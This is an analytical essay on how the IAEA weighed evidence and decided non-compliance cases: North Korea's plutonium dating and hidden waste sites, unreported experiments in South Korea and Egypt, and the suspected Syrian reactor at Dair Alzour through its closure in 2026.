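The formula assumes that purification removed all the americium. If it left 5 americium atoms for every 100 of plutonium-241, plutonium purified two years earlier would look three years old. North Korea could therefore have argued that the apparent 1989 campaign was really the declared 1990 campaign, which had left some americium behind. Two-year-old material would also look three years old if plutonium from the 1970s supplied about one in twenty of the plutonium-241 atoms in a sample.

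Neither argument can explain the 1991 date, because both errors make plutonium look older than it is. Plutonium from 1990 would look younger only if something had removed americium from it later. Workers might have purified the same batch again in 1991, or cleaned the glove boxes with a chemical that dissolved americium more readily than plutonium. Albright does not report that North Korea offered either explanation. Saying that it had purified the plutonium again would also have meant admitting to an undeclared operation in 1991.

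Mixing batches can also hide campaigns. If equal amounts of plutonium-241 from 1989 and 1991 ended up in one sample, the sample would appear to date from 1990. But mixing material of a single age cannot produce several different ages. So the possibility of mixing casts more doubt on the individual dates than on the conclusion that there was more than one campaign.

North Korea was well placed to contest the results because it had the plutonium, the waste and the plant's records, and on 9 February 1993 the IAEA sent it a list of the main inconsistencies. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), in which the IAEA made its case to all member states and the United Nations, gives no americium ratios, isotope fractions or margins of error, so outsiders can check the dating method but cannot recalculate the IAEA's dates.

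### Grams or kilograms

Blix told the Security Council that the analysis could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. IAEA inspectors considered two possibilities. North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel from the research reactor than it had declared, which would have yielded at most a few tens of grams. Or it might have removed more fuel from the Yongbyon reactor, which could have yielded several kilograms.

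Albright's figures show why the estimates were so far apart. The plutonium samples contained about 2.25 to 2.5% plutonium-240, which in a reactor of this type corresponds to roughly 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium per tonne of fuel. The rods that North Korea said it had reprocessed contained about 0.13 kilograms of plutonium, which implies some 450 kilograms of fuel, or about 70 rods. The whole core held about 50 tonnes of fuel, so if North Korea had replaced between half and all of it in 1989, the fuel it removed would have contained 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium, up to a hundred times as much as the declared rods.

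Both calculations use the same laboratory result and differ only in the assumed weight of fuel. The larger figure depends on US information that the reactor had been shut down for a long period in 1989. Secretary of Defense Les Aspin said the shutdown lasted 100 days, and another US official later said it was closer to 70. Albright thought North Korea could have unloaded at least half the core even in the shorter time.

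### The two suspected waste sites

Examining the waste was a promising way to find out how much plutonium there was. Blix said that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, 7 kilograms would leave about 1,400 cubic metres, which is difficult to hide.

In September 1992 North Korea let IAEA officials visit two places that they suspected were related to nuclear waste. The officials concluded that one had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other was a building about 150 metres east of the Radiochemical Laboratory, where they saw a single storey containing some military equipment.

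The IAEA later received US satellite pictures of the same building taken at different stages of its construction. They showed a lower storey, now buried, and two trenches running towards the Radiochemical Laboratory that might have held pipes. Other pictures showed a second location, which North Korea had covered with earth and planted with trees. Its earlier layout resembled a waste site at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, that the IAEA knew from its inspections in Iraq. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) calls the two places Building 500 and the Old Waste Site.

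Blix said the waste site was covered in the autumn of 1992, while inspections were under way. A US official told Albright that North Korea had camouflaged both sites shortly before inspections began. Both dates are consistent with concealment, but the work could have been a reaction to inspectors' questions only if Blix's date is right.

### The request for a special inspection

The IAEA first asked for an informal visit, which Blix thought North Korea would find easier to accept. When that failed, he formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. North Korea's safeguards agreement allowed the IAEA to do this if it decided that the state's information and explanations were not enough for the agency to do its job. A special inspection can include places outside the routine programme. Findlay records earlier special inspections, including one that Romania requested in 1992, but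 the IAEA had never before demanded one at a site that a state had not declared.

The IAEA and the state must consult before a special inspection, and access to additional places normally requires the state's agreement. Blix needed the Board to use its power to require "essential and urgent" steps so that he could demand access without first settling a dispute over it.

North Korea objected that both places were non-nuclear military sites and that the IAEA was relying on information from a third party. IAEA officials answered that their own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so they could not ignore information about where the missing waste might be. They also said that a military presence did not exempt a site from inspection.

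### The closed session of February 1993

The Board met from 22 to 25 February and held a closed session because the material was confidential. In that session, IAEA experts explained the inconsistencies and showed the satellite pictures. According to Findlay, this was the first time the IAEA had shared US intelligence with the Board. Perricos recalled that governors, who were used to discussion and prepared statements, had to sit quietly through a presentation about one country. North Korea's ambassador also saw the pictures and called them fake.

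The satellite pictures were easier to understand than isotope ratios. A governor could see that a building had two storeys in one picture and a single storey in the next, and the comparison with Tuwaitha gave a reason to think the covered location was a waste site. But she could not easily check whether the pictures were genuine. As Perricos noted, intelligence agencies still controlled such images, so a sceptical government could not buy its own. The pictures also came from a country that North Korea regarded as an enemy.

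The measurements and the images supported different parts of the case. The measurements, if correct, showed that North Korea's account of one campaign was wrong and that some plutonium and waste were missing from the declaration. They did not show how much was missing or where it was. The images identified two places where the waste might be, both apparently large enough to hold a great deal of it, and suggested that someone had tried to hide them. If the images had been fake, the IAEA would still have had its inconsistencies but would have known less about where to look. The images did not show what was inside the two sites, and the September visit had cleared another suspected site, which showed that such suspicions could be mistaken. They would therefore have been weak evidence of undeclared plutonium if the laboratories had been wrong.

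On 25 February the Board declared access to the two sites and to further information "essential and urgent". It did so without a vote, although Findlay notes that Brazil, China, India and Russia had opposed ordering North Korea to accept the inspection.

### Refusal and the finding of non-compliance

On 10 March North Korea said it could not consider receiving inspectors during Team Spirit, a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea. Two days later it announced that it would leave the NPT. In its statement, which the IAEA attached to its formal report, North Korea said that the United States had fabricated the intelligence and that accepting the inspection would lead to demands to open one military site after another. It also accused the IAEA of a double standard for ignoring its request for inspections of US bases in South Korea.

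On 16 March the atomic energy minister, Choi Hak Gun, wrote that Blix had earlier promised to review the inconsistencies and accepted that the agency could make mistakes. Blix replied that the accusations of bias were unfair and offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, as long as inspectors could still take samples. North Korea again refused to discuss a special inspection.

On 1 April 1993 the Board found North Korea in non-compliance. Findlay gives the vote as 28 to 2, with China and Libya against and India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstaining. The Director General's report to the Board gave North Korea's refusal of access and failure to cooperate as the grounds for non-compliance. The Board also found, under paragraph 19, that the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion. It did not find that North Korea had made a particular amount of plutonium or had diverted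 any to weapons.

The measurements and images gave the IAEA grounds to ask for access, and North Korea had openly refused. Governors could therefore vote for the resolution without deciding whether a campaign had taken place in 1989 or whether the building had a basement full of waste. This made the finding easier to defend but left the technical dispute unresolved.

The Board reported the matter to the Security Council, which on 11 May called on North Korea to comply. The United Nations voting record (1993) shows 13 votes in favour and none against, with China and Pakistan abstaining. When IAEA officials went to Pyongyang in September, North Korea demanded that the agency apologise for using "false information from the third country", according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993). North Korea declined to discuss the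 inconsistencies.

### The evidence lost in 1994

The used fuel offered another way to check how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea said the reactor still held almost all its original fuel from 1986. Inspectors could have tested whether the irradiation matched eight years of operation by measuring rods from known positions in the core. But in May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor without letting the IAEA select and secure those rods.

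North Korea offered to let inspectors sample the rods later, from the storage pond. Albright reports that the IAEA refused because nobody would know which part of the core each rod had come from. A laboratory could still have measured a rod's irradiation accurately, but without the rod's position in the core, the result would not have shown whether the fuel was original. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) states that the opportunity was gone by early June and that the agency considered the loss irreversible.

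North Korea also became more cautious about samples. Environmental sampling was the kind of test that had exposed the inconsistencies. *IAEA's Activities in North Korea*, a 1998 report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that North Korea was still refusing it at some plants where it allowed other measurements. In December 2002 the IAEA still could not verify North Korea's 1992 declaration.

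## South Korea and Egypt, 2004 to 2005: breaches not called non-compliance

In 2004 and 2005 the Board considered two countries that, unlike North Korea, admitted most of what the Secretariat had found. Scientists in South Korea had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without reporting it to the IAEA. Egypt had failed to report uranium, thorium and a series of experiments. The Board found neither country in non-compliance, although it found Libya and Iran in non-compliance in the same period. Because little of the evidence was in dispute, the outcomes depended mainly on where the Board set its threshold for non-compliance.

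### South Korea's laser experiments

South Korea's additional protocol came into force in February 2004. When the government submitted its first declaration under the protocol on 23 August, it told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. The scientists vaporised uranium metal and used lasers tuned to give only the uranium-235 atoms an electric charge, so that a charged plate could collect them.

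According to the Director General's report to the Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (IAEA, 2004), the scientists started with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium and produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. The average enrichment was 10.2% and the highest was 77%. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched at 20% or above, and weapon designers usually want about 90%. The 200 milligrams contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, more than a million times as much.

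To check these figures, inspectors modelled the declared equipment on a computer and found that the reported enrichment levels were consistent with it. Early measurements of the product also gave an average enrichment of about 10%. But South Korea had supplied the product, and the IAEA was still assessing samples from the equipment when the Director General reported.

The uranium came from about 154 kilograms of metal that scientists had made in the 1980s, also without reporting it. Inspectors verified the 133 kilograms that remained. They could not confirm the original amount because South Korea had dismantled the laboratories in 1994.

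### Plutonium from 1982

The IAEA had found signs of the plutonium work seven years before the Board heard about it. In November 1997 it detected two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium in samples from a research reactor site in Seoul. The samples came from hot cells, the shielded rooms where staff handle highly radioactive material. Sampling hot cells was still fairly new, so the agency treated the result with caution. It raised the matter in December 1999, but South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium separation. More samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea admitted the experiment in March 2004.

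South Korean scientists irradiated a small fuel assembly for 82 days in 1981. It contained 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. In April and May 1982 they dissolved the assembly and tried to extract plutonium from part of the solution. South Korea's accounts for 31 May 1982 still listed the assembly as being in the reactor, and in 1983 the country reported it as a discarded assembly that had never been irradiated.

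South Korea said the assembly had contained 0.7 grams of plutonium, and the IAEA calculated an amount of the same order. The significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kilograms, over 11,000 times as much. Sample analysis confirmed that the separation had taken place no later than 1982. South Korea said that no operating records survived, so inspectors had little evidence of how the scientists meant to use the results.

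### What the South Korean government knew

South Korea said that its government had neither known of nor authorised the experiments, and that it discovered the laser work only in June 2004. KAERI's president had authorised that work, and about 14 of the institute's scientists had taken part.

The IAEA had asked to visit KAERI's laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. The agency requested the visits as a "transparency measure", which suggests it was asking for cooperation rather than insisting on a right. In March 2004 South Korea let inspectors in but did not let them take environmental samples, and it still maintained, falsely, that the laser programme had used no nuclear material. If the government's account is true, officials may have repeated the claim in good faith, but the Director General's report contains no independent evidence either way.

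The report listed four groups of "failures" to report material, activities and plant designs. The Director General called the nature of the work and the failure to report it in time "a matter of serious concern". He also noted that the quantities were not significant, that South Korea was now cooperating actively and that nothing indicated the experiments had continued.

The Board considered the report, dated 11 November 2004, on 26 November. It agreed on a conclusion, read by its Chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada, and published by the IAEA (2004), but adopted no resolution. The Board shared the Director General's "serious concern", welcomed South Korea's corrective actions and asked the Director General to report further "as appropriate". He made no further special report on the country, although the Secretariat still had open questions, including why samples of uranium said to come from a Korean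 mine were depleted. The Board released the report the same day, so outsiders could at least compare its facts with its conclusion.

### Egypt's undeclared material

The Egyptian case began with published science. IAEA staff noticed papers describing materials and experiments that Egypt had not declared, and inspectors visited the nuclear research centre at Inshas in October 2004. As Goldschmidt recounts, the Director General reported in February 2005 that Egypt had failed to declare:

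- 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate product in making uranium metal or the gas used for enrichment;
- 3 kilograms of uranium metal and 9.5 kilograms of thorium compounds;
- unused fuel rods enriched to 10%, some of which scientists had dissolved in experiments;
- the irradiation of uranium and thorium targets between 1990 and 2003, and their dissolution in three laboratories.

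Irradiating thorium produces uranium-233, which, like plutonium, can fuel a bomb. Egypt replied that it had been unsure of its obligations, especially for small quantities used in research. The Arms Control Association reported that the agency's findings so far agreed with Egypt's account and showed no sign of a weapons programme. The Director General nevertheless called Egypt's "repeated failures" to report "a matter of concern". The Board again issued only a Chair's conclusion, and this time it did not ask for the report to be made public.

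*The IAEA Reports on Egypt* (Goldschmidt 2009) drew attention to a one-page account in the Safeguards Implementation Report for 2008. After October 2006, Egypt had searched its holdings and found more unreported items, including depleted uranium. Samples from Inshas in 2007 and 2008 contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Egypt suggested that the particles came from contaminated transport containers, but the IAEA had not identified the source. The Secretariat nevertheless told the Board that the issues raised in 2005 were "no longer outstanding", without explaining how Egypt had resolved them. It also drew the usual conclusion that Egypt's declared material remained in peaceful activities, which was correct but did not cover the material Egypt had left undeclared.

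Some of the dispute never reached the Board. Findlay writes that Egypt's ambassador accused the agency of incompetence or ill intent after an official mentioned the particles at a conference. ElBaradei, himself an Egyptian, threatened to give the Board a detailed account of the disorder his staff had found in Egypt, and a conciliatory letter arrived within days. He could make that threat only because he had a choice about what to report, and that choice also meant that governors did not hear from him what his staff had found.

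### "Failures" and "breaches"

| State and decision | What it had not reported | Director General's words | Board's label | Report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, March 2004 | Work towards uranium enrichment, as part of a weapons programme | "in breach of its obligation to comply" | Non-compliance | "for information purposes only" |
| South Korea, November 2004 | Laser enrichment, plutonium separation, uranium metal | "failures"; "a matter of serious concern" | "serious concern" | None |
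| Egypt, 2005 | Uranium and thorium, irradiation and dissolution experiments | "repeated failures"; "a matter of concern" | None beyond the Director General's words | None |
| Iran, September 2005 | Centrifuge tests, uranium processing and other experiments | "breaches of its obligation to comply" | Non-compliance | Postponed until February 2006 |

The Director General avoided the word "non-compliance" in all four cases, but the Board made a finding of non-compliance only where he had written "breach". His wording may have influenced the Board, or he may have chosen it to suit the result he expected. There is little legal difference between a "breach" and a failure to report, since a state that fails to report what its agreement requires has also breached the agreement.

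The Board did not reserve the word "failure" for lesser offences. *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 2004) forwarded to the Security Council the Board's resolution finding that Libya's "past failures" to meet its agreement "constituted non-compliance". Eight months later, the same word described South Korea's conduct, but the Board made no such finding. The choice of a Chair's conclusion over a resolution does not explain the difference either, because in 1992 the Board used a Chair's statement to find Romania in non-compliance.

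### The case for different outcomes

Australia told the Board in November 2004 that not every breach of a safeguards agreement amounts to non-compliance. Because the Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, Australia wanted to reserve the term for breaches that might affect international peace and security. It argued that the South Korean experiments were small and short, and that nothing linked them to a continuing programme. Carlson similarly takes non-compliance to mean a material breach, one that bears on the purpose of the agreement. He thinks innocent causes such as poor training help explain both the South Korean and the Egyptian failures.

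Peter Jenkins, a former British governor, looked for what the cases that the Board found serious enough to report had in common. Findlay lists the five features he identified:

- work related to making material for weapons;
- material missing from safeguards;
- a policy of concealment;
- deliberate failure to declare;
- grounds to suspect that the state wanted the capacity to produce nuclear weapons.

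South Korea clearly had the first two. Whether it had the next two depends on whether what the president of a national institute knew counts as the state's knowledge. Nobody reported evidence of the fifth.

Defenders of the Board usually cite quantity, cooperation and intent, which explain the four outcomes to different degrees. Quantity explains them poorly. Goldschmidt notes that Iran had used about 30 kilograms of uranium metal in undeclared experiments, while South Korea had made about five times as much without reporting it. Cooperation does not explain the findings of non-compliance, because the Board praised Libya's cooperation in the same resolution that found it in non-compliance. It does help explain why the Board reported Libya for information only.

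Intent fits these cases best. Libya had admitted to a weapons programme, and the Board held that Iran had followed a policy of concealment. Even Goldschmidt saw no grounds for concluding that South Korea or Egypt had systematically tried to evade safeguards. But intent is also the hardest of the three to establish from samples and accounts. Findlay adds that North Korea's failure to declare small amounts of material turned out to be an early sign of a weapons programme, while South Korea's did not. A governor voting on a small breach cannot know whether it is such a sign.

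### Goldschmidt's case for a general rule

Goldschmidt was head of the Department of Safeguards when both reports went to the Board. According to Heinonen, he had been keen to accuse Egypt formally of non-compliance. Goldschmidt considers both countries clear cases of non-compliance because they had used undeclared material in sensitive work over many years. In his view, publication in scientific journals does not excuse Egypt, because otherwise a state running a secret programme could publish something about its experiments and later call the omission an oversight.

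He cites two political reasons: in November 2004 the Board had not yet made a finding against Iran, whose violations were much more severe, and South Korea was taking part in the talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. Findlay says the US government was divided. Some officials did not want an ally treated like Iran, while John Bolton, then an undersecretary of state, suggested that a report to the Security Council could help show that South Korea was not seeking weapons. The US ambassador eventually told the Board that the case did not merit such a report.

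Goldschmidt accuses Iran of exploiting an inconsistency that lay partly in the wording of the reports. Iran argued that its referral had no legal basis because inspectors had never reported any "non-compliance". Goldschmidt proposes that special reports count as reports of non-compliance by default, and he lists breaches he considers clear cases, including failure to declare material, undeclared production and obstruction of inspectors. He also wants the Board to correct its precedents by retroactively finding South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance, while praising their cooperation and informing the Security Council "for information purposes only".

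Two further proposals would attach fixed consequences to a finding of non-compliance. One would have the Security Council require any state found in non-compliance and not cooperating fully to suspend enrichment and reprocessing. The other would require a state that left the NPT after such a finding to give up the nuclear equipment and material it had received under safeguards. Neither would have applied to South Korea, which cooperated and stayed in the treaty. But fixed consequences would give governments a stronger reason to avoid making that finding against a friendly state.

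Goldschmidt's rule would still leave much to judgement. He accepts that most of Egypt's failures would not have justified a special report individually, but that their number and duration did. Somebody in the Secretariat would therefore have to decide when small failures together justified a report. He also accepts that the Board need not make a formal finding if it thinks the circumstances do not warrant one.

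Findlay rejects the retroactive resolutions as a kind of double jeopardy, but he agrees that the Board should report such cases to the Security Council at least for information. Such a report seems the better course for a case like South Korea's. Only eight months earlier, the Board had named a breach and recognised cooperation in the same resolution on Libya.

### The same findings, two years apart

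Operating records might have shown why the Korean scientists separated plutonium, and a confirmed source for the particles at Inshas might have ruled out undeclared enrichment. Even a more precise measurement of the 200 milligrams, however, would not have settled whether an experiment of that size, by scientists whose government denied knowing about it, was non-compliance. Governors needed a rule to decide that, but in the conclusion on South Korea the Chair only listed mitigating facts, without saying which had been decisive.

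Iran's case is a clearer example because the Board considered the same findings twice. The Director General reported Iran's breaches in November 2003, just after Iran had promised to suspend enrichment and sign an additional protocol, and the Board did not find Iran in non-compliance. On 24 September 2005, the Board resolved that the breaches "as detailed in" that same 2003 report constituted non-compliance (IAEA, 2005). The vote was 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions, and South Korea reportedly voted in favour. The Secretariat had confirmed the findings in the meantime, but the larger change was that Iran had resumed uranium conversion in August 2005 and its agreement with the European governments had collapsed.

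## Syria, 2008 to 2011: a destroyed building that was "very likely" a reactor

Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, on 6 September 2007. Syria denied that the building had been a nuclear reactor, whereas South Korea and Egypt had not denied the basic facts in their cases. By the end of October 2007, Syria had removed much of the equipment and material, then demolished and buried what was left. Inspectors did not reach the site until June 2008.

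The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), a report to the Board known as GOV/2011/30, sets out the Secretariat's case. The agency had received information that Syria was building a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor with North Korean help. In this type of reactor, graphite slows the neutrons so that the reactor can run on natural uranium, and gas carries the heat away. North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon is the same type. The alleged Syrian reactor was not yet operating and held no nuclear material.

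Syria said the building was a military installation connected with missiles. It added that the area could not have supported a reactor, because electricity was unreliable, treated water was scarce and the country had too few trained people.

### The building and its water supply

Commercial satellite images from 2001 to 2007 showed that the building's outer dimensions were similar to those of the Yongbyon reactor, once analysts allowed for the part below ground. This is fairly weak evidence, since known reactors of this type vary in layout, as the IAEA noted, and buildings of several shapes could have housed one.

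The evidence about the interior was stronger, but most of it came from other governments. Two member states supplied images taken shortly after the bombing. In these, the IAEA identified a large central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield, a containment structure, shielding for heat exchangers and a pond for used fuel. It then bought a radar image, which agreed with the others as far as its resolution allowed. One member state had also released photographs of a reactor vessel, said to come from the site. If genuine, they would have come close to proving that the building was a reactor, but the agency said only that they were "not inconsistent" with its estimate of the size of the containment structure.

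Syria's account of the water supply was easier to test. Syria said the pumps by the river and at the site served a civilian water treatment plant about 5 kilometres to the east. Before the bombing, however, pipes carried river water to the building, another pipe ran from the building back to the river, and nothing connected the pumps to the treatment plant. After the bombing, Syria removed parts of the return pipe and laid a new pipe to the treatment plant. Another analyst could repeat this comparison using images from before and after the bombing, and Syria could have answered it with construction drawings.

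The pumps could have cooled a reactor with a heat output of 25 megawatts, the size alleged. Other industrial plants also need cooling water, so the pipes are stronger evidence against Syria's explanation than for a reactor. The IAEA also found buried high-voltage equipment, which it called "possibly sufficient" for a reactor. It noted the site's stable ground and sparse population, but many places along the river probably share these features.

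Syria's purchases added to the suspicion. Between 2002 and 2006, its atomic energy commission bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. Syria said the barite was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. The commission also stopped deliveries after the bombing. The IAEA concluded only that it could not exclude a nuclear use. Syria had also tried to buy large amounts of graphite and pumping equipment, which it said were for civilian purposes, but it provided no documents to support this.

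### What environmental samples can establish

In June 2008 inspectors took environmental samples at the site, which turned out to contain uranium particles. Environmental sampling is the most reproducible kind of evidence in the Syrian file. A typical sample goes through these steps:

1. An inspector puts on fresh gloves, opens a kit that IAEA staff packed in a clean room, and wipes a surface with a cotton cloth. She takes several swipes at each place and double-bags them.
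2. The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, replaces the labels with codes, so that outside analysts do not know which country they are testing.
3. The laboratory screens the swipes for radioactivity and sends some to outside laboratories that belong to its Network of Analytical Laboratories. It stores others in case someone needs to repeat the work.
4. Analysts either dissolve a whole swipe and measure its average composition, or search it for single particles and measure the isotopes in each.

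The search for single particles matters because one speck of highly enriched uranium among thousands of natural uranium specks would hardly change the sample's average isotopic composition. Instruments can measure the isotopes in a speck of uranium oxide only a thousandth of a millimetre across, which weighs about five trillionths of a gram.

Such small quantities make contamination a serious risk. The laboratories therefore test unused cloths, which should be clean, and the IAEA sends them samples whose composition it already knows. It also compares results between laboratories. Suppose two of them report values x₁ and x₂ for the same material, with standard uncertainties u₁ and u₂. A common test is that the results agree if:

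|x₁ − x₂| ≤ 2√(u₁² + u₂²)

If one laboratory finds 0.72% uranium-235 and another finds 0.75%, each with an uncertainty of 0.02, the difference is 0.03 and the limit is about 0.057, so they agree. A third laboratory reporting 0.90% with the same uncertainty would fail the test, and somebody would have to find out why. In practice, the laboratories often measure different particles from the same place, so they also compare ranges of values.

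The IAEA reported a "significant number" of uranium particles from Dair Alzour. They had the isotopic composition of natural uranium but were anthropogenic, meaning that people had processed the material. GOV/2011/30 does not give the number of particles, name the laboratories or state the margins of error, so a governor could learn that the method was repeatable but could not check this result.

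Even a perfect measurement would not have shown where the particles came from, because natural uranium has almost the same mix of isotopes everywhere. The particles also did not fit neatly with the allegation, according to which no nuclear material had entered the reactor. Workers or equipment might have carried uranium dust from a place that made fuel, but in 2011 the IAEA could not say that this had happened.

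Syria said the uranium came from the missiles that destroyed the building. Uranium munitions normally contain depleted uranium, not natural uranium, and the IAEA judged from the particles' shape and distribution that there was a "low probability" that munitions or wind had brought them there. Inspectors could have tested Syria's explanation further with a sample of the missile fragments, but Syria did not give them access to the remains of the munitions, and Israel provided no additional information.

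The samples also contained graphite and stainless steel. The graphite particles were too small to test for the exceptional purity that reactor graphite requires. The steel was suitable for nuclear use but also for other purposes.

In another Syrian case, inspectors could check the origin of undeclared uranium because they had access to its suspected source. In 2008 and 2009 they found undeclared types of uranium particle at a small research reactor near Damascus. Syria first blamed laboratory reference materials or a transport container, but further samples supported neither explanation. It then admitted that staff had made tens of grams of a uranium compound without reporting it, using uranium concentrate from a plant at Homs. Inspectors sampled the concentrate in April 2011 and found nothing inconsistent with this account, so the Secretariat returned the matter to routine safeguards.

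### From separate findings to "very likely"

The IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor" and that Syria should have declared it. It based this on four findings: the building resembled a reactor of the alleged type, the site could have supported one, the samples indicated nuclear work, and the building could not have served the purpose that Syria claimed. The IAEA stated without qualification that Syria should have declared the building, although that depends entirely on the building having been a reactor.

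GOV/2011/30 gives no figure for "very likely" and does not indicate how much each finding counted. According to a footnote, the agency must draw "reasonable" inferences from all the available information. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Director General, Yukiya Amano, called the conclusion the agency's "best assessment".

Other organisations have defined "very likely". US intelligence agencies have used it for a probability of 80 to 95% since 2015, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for 90% or more. Governors who assumed different meanings could vote differently.

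The way that findings combine matters as much as the label. In probability theory, each finding multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is if the building was a reactor than if it was not:

final odds = starting odds × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Suppose, for illustration, that the starting odds of a reactor are 1 to 4 and three findings have ratios of 5, 4 and 3. Multiplying these gives final odds of 60 to 4, or 15 to 1, a probability of about 94%. But the formula works only if each ratio takes the earlier findings into account. If the finding with a ratio of 4 only repeats information from the others, its ratio should be 1. The final odds are then 3.75 to 1, a probability of about 79%. Under either definition, "very likely" would fit the first result but not the second.

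Some of the Syrian evidence overlapped in this way. Several readings of the building's interior relied on images from the same governments, and analysts already knew what type of reactor to look for. The swipes, the pipes and the agency's own radar image were more independent. The IAEA also tested Syria's explanation that the building was a missile installation, and found its hatches and construction unsuitable for missiles. It did not discuss any other use besides a reactor, so governors could not tell which alternatives staff had considered and rejected.

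### The vote in June 2011

On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. Seventeen members voted in favour, six voted against and eleven abstained, with Mongolia absent, according to Naharnet's *IAEA Reports Syria to Security Council over Secret Reactor Claims*. Azerbaijan, China, Ecuador, Pakistan, Russia and Venezuela opposed the resolution, and the abstainers included Argentina, Brazil, Chile, India, Peru and South Africa. The resolution passed with the support of fewer than half the members because the Board's rules do not count abstentions as votes.

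The Board treated as fact what the Director General had called "very likely". As the EU (2026) later recalled in a statement to governors, the Board found that "the undeclared construction" and the failure to provide information constituted non-compliance. A body that must decide has to do this at some point, but the Board did not say how likely a conclusion must be before it can be treated as fact.

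Diplomats from abstaining countries told Arms Control Today that the case for referral was too weak, and pointed to the words "very likely" (*IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*). The magazine also quotes a statement that the site no longer existed and so posed no threat to international peace. That objection would have applied even if the evidence had been conclusive. *The IAEA and Syria* (Hibbs, 2011) recounts supporters' argument that the credibility of safeguards was at stake after almost four years of Syrian defiance. The Security Council took no action.

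### The uranium found in 2026

The case changed little until after the fall of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In September 2025 the IAEA reported that samples it had taken in 2024 contained a significant number of processed natural uranium particles. The samples came from one of three locations with suspected links to Dair Alzour, which the agency had not had enough information to assess in 2011. The IAEA drew no conclusion from the particles, and the new Syrian authorities said they had no information that might explain them, according to Report.az's *IAEA finds uranium traces in Syria linked to site bombed by Israel*.

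On 17 July 2026, Syria told the IAEA about an undeclared site. Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, said inspectors had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach what was hidden there (ABC News, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). They verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. About 55 tonnes of it was in fuel rods, close to the roughly 50 tonnes in a full core at Yongbyon. This is much stronger evidence than a few particles, because somebody had evidently prepared to fuel a reactor of about the size alleged.

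Excavation at Dair Alzour also uncovered cooling infrastructure "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. The agency listed three facilities that the former government should have declared: the reactor, a plant that made its fuel and a storage facility. The fuel plant is a plausible source of the particles from 2008, but its existence does not prove that they came from there. Results from newer environmental samples were still pending.

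News reports differ on how certain the Secretariat now is. *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) said the confidential report had confirmed that the site was a reactor under construction. A week later, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) said the same report had confirmed that it was "very likely" one. People without access to the report could not tell whether the agency had become more confident or had repeated its old phrase.

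The Board closed the file by consensus on 9 September 2026. Its resolution ended the 2011 provisions and stated that Syria was no longer in non-compliance, but asked Grossi to keep reporting on the excavation and other work. The next day, Farrey (2026) delivered *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, a joint statement in which France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States urged Tehran to take a different path, "as we have seen elsewhere in the Board this week". The statement did not name Syria, but the phrase is hard to read as referring to anything else.

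Closing the file left some questions unanswered. Farrey (2026), speaking for Britain in *Syria*, said the origin of the uranium was still to be explained. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, said the full extent of the project and of North Korea's role remained unknown, according to Zappei and Colborne (2026), in *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*. Grossi said the former government's intentions "cannot be judged".

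Iran's delegation still objected to the Secretariat's handling of the case, arguing in *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026) that conclusions should not rest solely on third-party information, satellite images or uncorroborated inferences, and that the Board should not have acted on "non-conclusive assessments". The word "solely" does not describe GOV/2011/30 fairly, since inspectors had taken their own samples and seen the pumps. But the complaint about inconclusive evidence remains, because the discovery of the fuel shows that the conclusion was correct, not that the evidence available at the time justified much confidence in it. Checking whether the Secretariat is right as often as "very likely" implies would require comparing many such judgements with what later came to light, and the IAEA has made few that anyone could check.

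### Standards of proof in other bodies

Investigators of chemical attacks in Syria faced similar problems, including sites they could not visit and a government that denied the allegations, but they stated how sure they had to be to reach a finding. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, set up a team to identify those responsible. In its first report, in April 2020, the team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. It explained that international fact-finding bodies commonly use this standard, which is lower than a criminal court's.

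In 2016, an earlier joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations graded evidence as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient. It described sufficient evidence as credible and reliable evidence on which it could make a finding, and it named a responsible party only where the evidence was at least sufficient. Readers could therefore see that it had examined some attacks and decided that the evidence was insufficient.

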